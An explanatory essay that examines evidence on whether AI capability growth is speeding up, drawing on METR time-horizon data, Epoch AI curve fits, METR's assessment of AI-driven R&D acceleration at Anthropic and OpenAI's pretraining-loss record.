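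He puts more weight on the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for the speed-up from dividing up work:

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/n)

Here s is the share of the work that can be divided and n is how many times faster that share gets done. If agents can take over 80% of research and do it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. If they do it a thousand times as fast, research still goes slightly less than five times as fast, because people do the remaining 20% at the old pace. Five years of progress in one year would be extraordinary, but not an explosion. The limit rises if AI learns to do some of the remaining 20%, so Lambert's conclusion depends on that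 20% staying hard to automate.

The policy writer Dean Ball expects an even larger workforce. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. One can accept that forecast without a formula for how much the new workers will achieve. Lambert accepts that companies will have 10,000 AI workers in a data centre but doubts that anyone can direct them all at one problem.

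By October, Lambert (2026) was making more specific predictions in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He thinks that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. He finds it reasonable to expect that some pretraining research, at least model design and data selection, will be automated within two to three years. He also expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to fall almost exponentially. This is consistent with his doubts about capability, because cost, unlike capability, has a unit. He expects this trend to end, since he thinks companies will collect the easy savings in a few years.

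Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, quotes a similar view from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo predicts that people who expect an explosion within a few years will prove "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". He thinks superintelligence is more than eight years away, but that AI will move so fast in the meantime that people who predicted it sooner will seem to have been right. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also separates direction from speed. A person can accept that AI is heading towards automating its own development, surpassing human experts and transforming the economy, but doubt the claimed speed and scale.

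Lambert also argues that AI will not cross thresholds such as "remote worker" at a single moment, because its abilities are so unlike a person's. The forecasts he reports from a podcast with three AI researchers are consistent with this. Charlie O'Neill expects an AI that can do a month of ordinary office work within one or two years, but thinks it will take five to ten years for AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman estimates about one year for the first and about two for the second. Lambert mostly agreed with the group's description of what current techniques can do but was surprised by their dates, so people who agree about the present can evidently still make very different forecasts. When Lambert interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in September 2026, both stressed their own uncertainty.

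The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects less from the same developments. He argues that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate achievements, and none guarantees the next. Even if AI could do every task that people can specify in most office jobs, he predicts no sudden change, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. Lambert expects much faster progress over the next few years than Narayanan does, though both think human judgment will determine the pace.

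Without an exact law, planning is harder because plans can't rely on a single date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can change a forecast dramatically. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below even. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when automation comes later. Uncertainty about the curve is not a reason to favour later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says most forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred over the 18 months to October 2026.

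### What would prove it wrong

The claim that progress is "fast but irregular" can easily be made to fit any outcome. To mean something, it has to rule some outcomes out, and the other three views suggest which ones.

Lasting regularity would count against this view. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2029 and stayed within a factor of two of that trend, it would have followed one law through ten more doublings. Growth would then be close to literally exponential, at least for task length. If the doubling time instead shortened steadily over five or six doublings in a row, and did so in many unrelated skills, that would favour faster-than-exponential growth.

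A long stall would refute the claim that progress stays fast. Progress would no longer be fast by recent standards if the horizon doubled less than once in two years while compute kept growing and the tests still contained many tasks that the models failed. The claim about logarithmic returns would fail sooner, once large increases in compute consistently brought smaller gains than before.

The argument from irregular causes also implies that, if researchers solve problems in a field mainly by focusing on it, fields without special training data should improve later and by different amounts. A simultaneous jump in writing, scientific judgment and business strategy after training aimed only at mathematics and code would be strong evidence against that prediction. Lambert says foundational breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind about how far AI can improve itself.

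Some of the predictions that sound most definite do little to test Lambert's view against Patel's. Both expect AI to automate much of pretraining research by 2029. They disagree about the years that follow. Patel predicts that AI will soon match the best human experts in every field, while Lambert expects cheaper and better models of much the same kind, with abilities that remain uneven.

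## Whether the data can tell one curve from another

Forecasters who agree about the next few years can still disagree about later ones, so it would help to know whether existing measurements favour one type of curve. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted the capabilities of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, but several accelerating curves predicted the later models about equally well.

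### Eight curves and four measures

The first two measures were ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The researchers built the third from mathematics benchmarks that ranged from competition problems to FrontierMath. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools.

The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest growth, where y is the measure and t is the time in years. When the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line, the horizon in hours grows exponentially, so the last column shows how the horizon itself grows under each curve.

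| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | One constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | One constant doubling time for each group |
| Line with at most one break | Straight before and after the break | The doubling time changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Doublings per year rise, but more and more slowly |
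| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Doublings per year rise at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted later data, whereas Ge and colleagues tested theirs on the same data they had fitted them to. For METR's series, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to AI models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this until it ran out of data. The main score was the error on models released in the six months after the last one used in the fit, a period the researchers had chosen in advance.

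The choice of which models to plot can also change the shape of a curve. If companies start releasing models more often, a chart with one point per release can seem to show faster progress. The researchers therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that drew a line between successive record-holders and gave every day equal weight. Their main conclusions held in all four.

On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the earlier trend implied and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The researchers tested how firm this ranking was by dropping single models or short stretches of data and checking whether another curve came out ahead. On each measure, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a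 precise growth rate.

This is the best evidence so far for the view that growth has been exponential at two different rates, but it has weaknesses. The split relies on hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before the first one came out in September 2024. The split is also blurry, because in the same few months companies expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question. The three measures cover many of the same models and much the same skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

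None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison did not include an S-curve. The line with one break could still have revealed a slowdown.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working with five attempts and no tools, as WeirdML requires. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, too little to establish the old slope well, so a speed-up could have occurred without showing clearly.

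The measures diverged again in late 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss departed from its old trend but ECI and METR's own capability index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Both results can be right, because the loss measures only the first stage of training, but they lead to different conclusions about whether AI as a whole has changed pace.

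### Why several curves fit the same points

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared four shapes on METR's revised series: a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. Moss estimated each task's difficulty, each model's ability and the curve of ability over time together. All four shapes fitted about equally well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

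The curves differed much more in their forecasts than in their fit to the data. The quadratic reached a one-month horizon ten months before the straight line did, and a 125-year horizon in December 2029 instead of July 2032. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached a one-month horizon.

An accelerating curve and an exponential can be hard to tell apart over two years and still lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the doubling time of METR's time horizon falls from 7 months to 3.6 over two years, with the number of doublings per year rising steadily from 1.7 to 3.3. The horizon then doubles about five times. An exponential with the same start and end values has a constant doubling time of about 4.8 months. During this period, the two curves differ most at the halfway point, where the exponential is 32% higher. METR's intervals for individual models often extend a factor of two in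 each direction, so a handful of models could easily fail to reveal the difference. If both curves continue for another two years, the accelerating one ends up about nine times as high.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysis began with a range of plausible dates and used the data to narrow it. The range hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about whether such a date exists or when it would come. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Measurements can hardly distinguish growth that becomes infinite from growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite, near the border between the two.

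A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the data back to 2019 best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer series had a visible kink that was hard to fit with any single smooth curve. None of the four shapes had a sharp break, so the comparison could not test the two-rate account that did best in Epoch AI's study.

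### Two forecasts from one model

In February 2026, for example, Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table extends the 12-hour estimate at METR's old long-run rate and at the recent rate.

| Months after February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 |
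| 3 | 16 hours | 21 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 | 22 hours | 38 hours | 1.8 |
| 9 | 29 hours | 68 hours | 2.3 |
| 12 | 39 hours | 121 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 | about 130 hours | about 1,200 hours | 9.4 |

After three months, the two forecasts differ by five hours and both fall well inside the interval for the starting point, so a new measurement of equal quality could not show which was right. After two years, one forecast is a little over three working weeks and the other is more than half a working year.

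The working week that Faisal reported for the models of November 2026 does not settle the matter either. Taken as 40 hours, it lies between the 29 hours that the slow rate would give nine months after Opus 4.6 and the 68 hours that the fast rate would give. The doubling time would be about five months if measured from Opus 4.6, and about four if measured from Opus 4.5, which came three months earlier and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

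### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Very few tasks were hard enough to limit the estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon using only the tasks it had kept private, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. The model had done very well on the five public tasks from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how strongly a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

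The measured horizon also depends on the formula used to fit the success rate. The formula has only two adjustable numbers for each AI model, so results on very short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and pushes the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's measured horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

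Errors in the human times are harder to correct, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. When estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose lengths somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and projected the pattern back to zero noise. This reduced the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 to about seven hours and 40 minutes. Applying the same correction and using only private tasks gave five hours and 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on these exact figures, because equal amounts of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

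These corrections affect the newest models more than the older ones, so they could change the recent slope. On the revised tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just under ten months later, which implies a doubling time of slightly less than four months. Correcting the Opus 4.6 figure for noise lengthens the doubling time to five months, and also removing the public tasks lengthens it to almost seven. A line fitted through many models would change less, but in this two-model comparison, correcting one model's figure is enough to slow the recent trend to the old rate.

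METR's main calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, even when it comes from a single attempt or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in these times across the whole series, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time hardly changed.

That stability supports the estimated average rate of growth, but it is only weak evidence for the type of curve. A doubling time is calculated from the slope of a line that the analyst has assumed to be straight. That slope can stay steady however the analyst treats the human times, even if the true path bends away from the line.

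Other definitions of the horizon change the slope much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. Success rates fall on longer tasks for both people and AI models, and the new horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross. If the curves are almost parallel, a small improvement in the AI model moves the crossing point a long way. The horizon does grow faster under this definition, but that does not mean METR missed most of the progress.

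### Few leading models and a choice of start date

Each model gives only one point on a curve of growth over time, no matter how many times METR tests it. The public data behind METR's revised series contain about 24,000 runs, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts only ten models in them with a horizon of at least 100 minutes.

Repeated runs of a model on the same task also add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures. If every attempt were independent, about 60% would be. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so the eighth attempt adds little to what the first showed.

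METR's original and revised series show broadly similar trends, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because they share 155 tasks and more than 1,700 runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns against treating them as independent replications. Changing the testing software can also alter a model's result. When METR ran the original tasks on its new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though both changes were within the error ranges.

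Some leading models are missing from the data. METR has limited staff and cautions against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Its 2026 list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With so few points, one missing record-holder can make a steady rise look like a pause followed by a jump.

The analyst also has to decide where to start the line. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year recently (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (a doubling every 7.5 months). A line starting in 2019 mixes the two periods and describes neither very well. A line starting in 2024 describes recent growth better but rests on fewer models, and the analyst chooses that date after seeing that growth sped up then. People who choose a start date this way tend to pick the steepest stretch,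 and some of that steepness may be chance.

Even over a fixed period, the rate is uncertain. With the revised tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but the intervals for the two estimates overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days). The lower estimate therefore does not establish that growth was faster than METR had thought.

### Whether an hour always means the same difficulty

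All these comparisons use hours of human work as the scale. To check whether each doubling of length really adds the same difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve, f, to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In their simpler version, the odds of success follow

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the model's ability. The number β and the curve f are the same for every model. A model's 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals zero. The flatter f is there, the more a given gain in ability lengthens the horizon.

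The nearly flat stretch in difficulty found between two and 30 minutes can distort a growth curve. Suppose that each doubling of task length normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit in that range. Models that gain two units of ability a year would double their horizon every six months up to two minutes, every six weeks between two and 30 minutes, and every six months after that. The horizon's growth would seem to speed up and then slow down, although ability rose steadily.

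Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by holding out whole families of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. Both their versions did better than METR-style straight lines on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new formulas give nearly the same results, so the flat stretch is not a reason to doubt the growth since early 2025.

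It probably does not explain much of the earlier growth in METR's published figures either. When the researchers put their estimates of ability on METR's scale, the two series matched almost perfectly. METR's straight-line formula seems to have tracked ability well even where it misjudged the hours. METR calculates each horizon without using release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data and not from an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they object to reading every tenfold increase in hours as the same amount of progress.

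*BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis of METR's tasks, gives some support to the simpler assumption. A straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in task length. However, a line that fits well across a range from seconds to a full day can still be wrong over a short part of it.

The same problem could return with longer tasks, where it would matter more for forecasts. The revised collection has no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones will continue the pattern. Cotra suggests they might not, because a team can divide up a month-long project more easily than an hour of debugging. If AI systems learn to divide work in the same way, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on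 a project benefit from understanding all of it.

A bend in the horizon curve beyond 30 hours could come from how difficulty changes with task length as easily as from a change in how fast the models improve. If very long tasks are barely harder than 80-hour ones, the horizon will seem to grow faster than exponentially even if ability keeps rising at its old rate. If they are much harder, the same steady gains in ability will look like the top of an S-curve.

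### Data that would separate the curves

Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring a 50% horizon accurately requires many tasks near that length which the model completes about half the time. If horizons reach 130 to 1,200 hours by early 2028, METR will need tasks that take people weeks or months, and timing people on them would be very expensive. Having four people each attempt 30 tasks of 200 hours would take 24,000 hours, or 12 working years. Realistic tasks of that size also often need a person to grade them, because no automatic test captures everything that counts as success.

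More precise measurements would let researchers distinguish growth rates sooner. Suppose they measure one model now and another later, with independent errors. If each measurement's interval is proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, they need about a year and a half to tell a doubling time of 7 months from one of 3.6 months. The wait falls to about six months if they can measure each horizon to within 50% in either direction.

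Testing old and new models on the same tasks would also help, because it would keep researchers from mistaking a change in the tasks for a change in the rate of progress. This gets harder as companies withdraw older models, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before for its revised series. Researchers could preserve the comparison by running new tasks, including ones still far too hard for current models, on those models while they are available.

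Data from reasoning models alone will be the most useful for distinguishing a single change of pace from continuous acceleration. If their doubling time stays constant for several more years, that will support the two-rate account over smooth acceleration. If it keeps shrinking, a second straight line will no longer be enough to fit the trend. The same pattern would also need to appear in estimated ability, not only in task length in hours, because the doubling time could shorten without any faster growth in ability if difficulty barely rises with length among the long tasks.

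Measures that developers have not specifically trained for, such as WeirdML, would show how far any acceleration extends if they covered more than the one year of early models that Epoch AI had. Researchers can extend that history by testing older models that are still available.

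## What caused the speed-up of 2025 and 2026

Fitted curves can't yet show whether growth will keep speeding up, so it helps to know what caused the recent speed-up. Companies may have benefited from changes they can make only once, such as moving much of their computing power into reinforcement learning. If so, growth should slow when those gains run out. Or AI may now be doing enough of the research behind new models to keep the pace high and perhaps raise it further, through the feedback loop that Ord and Davidson analyse. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which opened some of their internal records in the last months of 2026.

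### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data that outsiders seldom see. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free use of their models.

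METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it covers little work where people disagree about what counts as success.

The main measurement behind this estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for chance errors but not for the analyst's choices. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9.

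The choice of which developers to include matters especially, because the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all of them. METR offers two explanations, as Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals could understate Anthropic's progress.

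The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the case for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. He thinks adding recent internal models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, made that case untenable.

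A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is harder to rule out. For *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data quite well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier Opus line, and a company gets the benefit of moving up a class only once. dprkay suspects the pace is now twice the old rate but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

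METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident, though, that Anthropic's training compute did not begin to grow faster.

Readers can't check the 80% for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed this evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together.

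The researchers in the published interviews don't all attribute the speed-up to AI either. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, dprkay notes, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

Still, METR's judgment deserves some weight because its staff saw the hidden data and had no financial stake in the answer. According to Mowshowitz, they also had not expected a substantial acceleration.

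The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

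### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

Training compute did not begin to grow faster, so better algorithms have to account for the whole speed-up. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three from algorithms, because compute still contributes one. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, their progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the likely range at 2.5 to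 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra represents this with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists use for inputs that work together:

R = k × L^½ × E^½

R is the rate of progress on algorithms, L is research labour, E is compute for experiments and k is a constant. The equal exponents mean that labour and compute matter equally. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling R takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

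Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to help sustain progress as ideas became harder to find, but Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold progress at the doubled pace. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

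Tenfold labour here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. This differs from having ten employees in place of one, since ten people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. The table applies the same formulas to METR's various figures, assuming that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

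| Overall progress | Progress on algorithms | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the labour needed falls from nine times to just under seven. The exponents matter even more. Tripling progress on algorithms takes about five times the labour if the exponent on labour is 0.7, and about 39 times if it is 0.3.

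The calculation also can't show that AI caused the speed-up, because it is based on that assumption. It shows how much AI must be helping if AI is the cause. Someone who finds a tenfold gain hard to believe therefore has a reason to doubt either that progress has doubled or that AI is mainly responsible.

Other estimates of the gain are lower, though most are older. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim from April 2026 of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work every hour without AI. The post called a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

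Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

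Under Cotra's formulas, these labour gains produce modest speed-ups. Twice the labour would make overall progress about 20% faster, and four times the labour would make it 50% faster. AI could therefore have helped researchers a great deal by mid-2026 without doubling the pace of progress. The twelvefold gain that staff report would be enough to double it, but that figure is based on their own impressions.

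### One doubling at each company

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. The top ECI score across all companies began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI found the same change. nostalgebraist attributes it to OpenAI, whose models began to improve faster, overtook the others and held the record for a while. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster in 2024.

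Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and appears in both ordinary ECI scores and AECI. Like OpenAI's, it was a sudden doubling of the slope, with roughly straight lines on either side. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the doubling in METR's assessment may be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's best score used to rise by 7 points a year and Anthropic's by 8, and that each company's rate later doubled. After OpenAI's rate doubles and while it leads, the industry's best score rises by 14 points a year. When Anthropic takes the lead at its own doubled rate, the industry's rate increases only from 14 to 16. If AI-assisted research had then doubled the industry's pace a second time, the best score would be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist says that this has not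 happened.

The comparison with 2024 is the strongest part of the argument. Coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up, so a company can evidently double its pace without much help from AI. A feedback loop would also tend to steepen the curve gradually as the tools improved, so the sudden change in Anthropic's trend fits a new training method somewhat better. But with so few data points, a gradual change could look sudden.

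This explanation fits Anthropic less easily, because the company had trained a reasoning model long before the break in its trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could already work through problems in writing before it answered. The explanation therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did and when, which outsiders don't know. However, METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training, as Mowshowitz notes, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

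The two accounts are compatible if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI has since kept it going. Cotra summarises METR's findings similarly, saying that a mix of causes started the acceleration and that AI is probably the main reason progress is still fast. The remaining disagreement is then over whether the gains from reinforcement learning would have run out by now.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of companies' computing budgets. dprkay thinks the fraction is already very high and perhaps impossible to double again. If so, Anthropic's pace should have begun to fall unless something else was replacing those gains. But OpenAI's slope stayed roughly constant after the break of 2024, which makes this less certain. Either the gains from reinforcement learning last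 longer than its growing share of compute alone would suggest, or other improvements took over at OpenAI too.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up, and reinforcement learning can't explain this because pretraining loss depends only on the first stage of training. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the company's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. He wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

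Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models, with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out a newer internal model that also appears on the chart. According to Techkoll, METR has since put the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

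Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a fall of 0.022 lowers perplexity by about 2%, while a fall of 0.156 lowers it by about 14%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about one half, as a geometric mean over the whole text. Loss would take about 11 months to fall from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but less than seven weeks at the new rate of 0.156 a year.

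The forum user gw thinks that OpenAI is mostly catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). That period ended with a model known as Spud, which arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated, and then trained larger models with computing power it had not yet fully used. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, long enough for another training run of the largest size, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

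OpenAI's record fits this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

Three years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year add up to a fall of about 0.18. Spread evenly over the whole period, that is about 0.05 a year, more than twice the old rate but only a third of the new one. If a backlog explains the speed-up, the factor of seven compares a catch-up with a stall, so it greatly overstates any lasting change in the pace of research. gw calls the backlog "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim that it is definitely the answer.

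Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test collection is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape but says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If uncorrected, that change, which came with GPT-4o in 2024, could have hidden some earlier improvement and made the line before the break too flat, but it can't have caused a faster fall in 2026.

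Another possibility is that OpenAI's loss, which was measured on code, improved faster than its models' general ability to predict text. A model that trains on more code will usually predict code better, even if it predicts other text no better than before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the amount of code in the training data among the unglamorous details from which companies can still gain.

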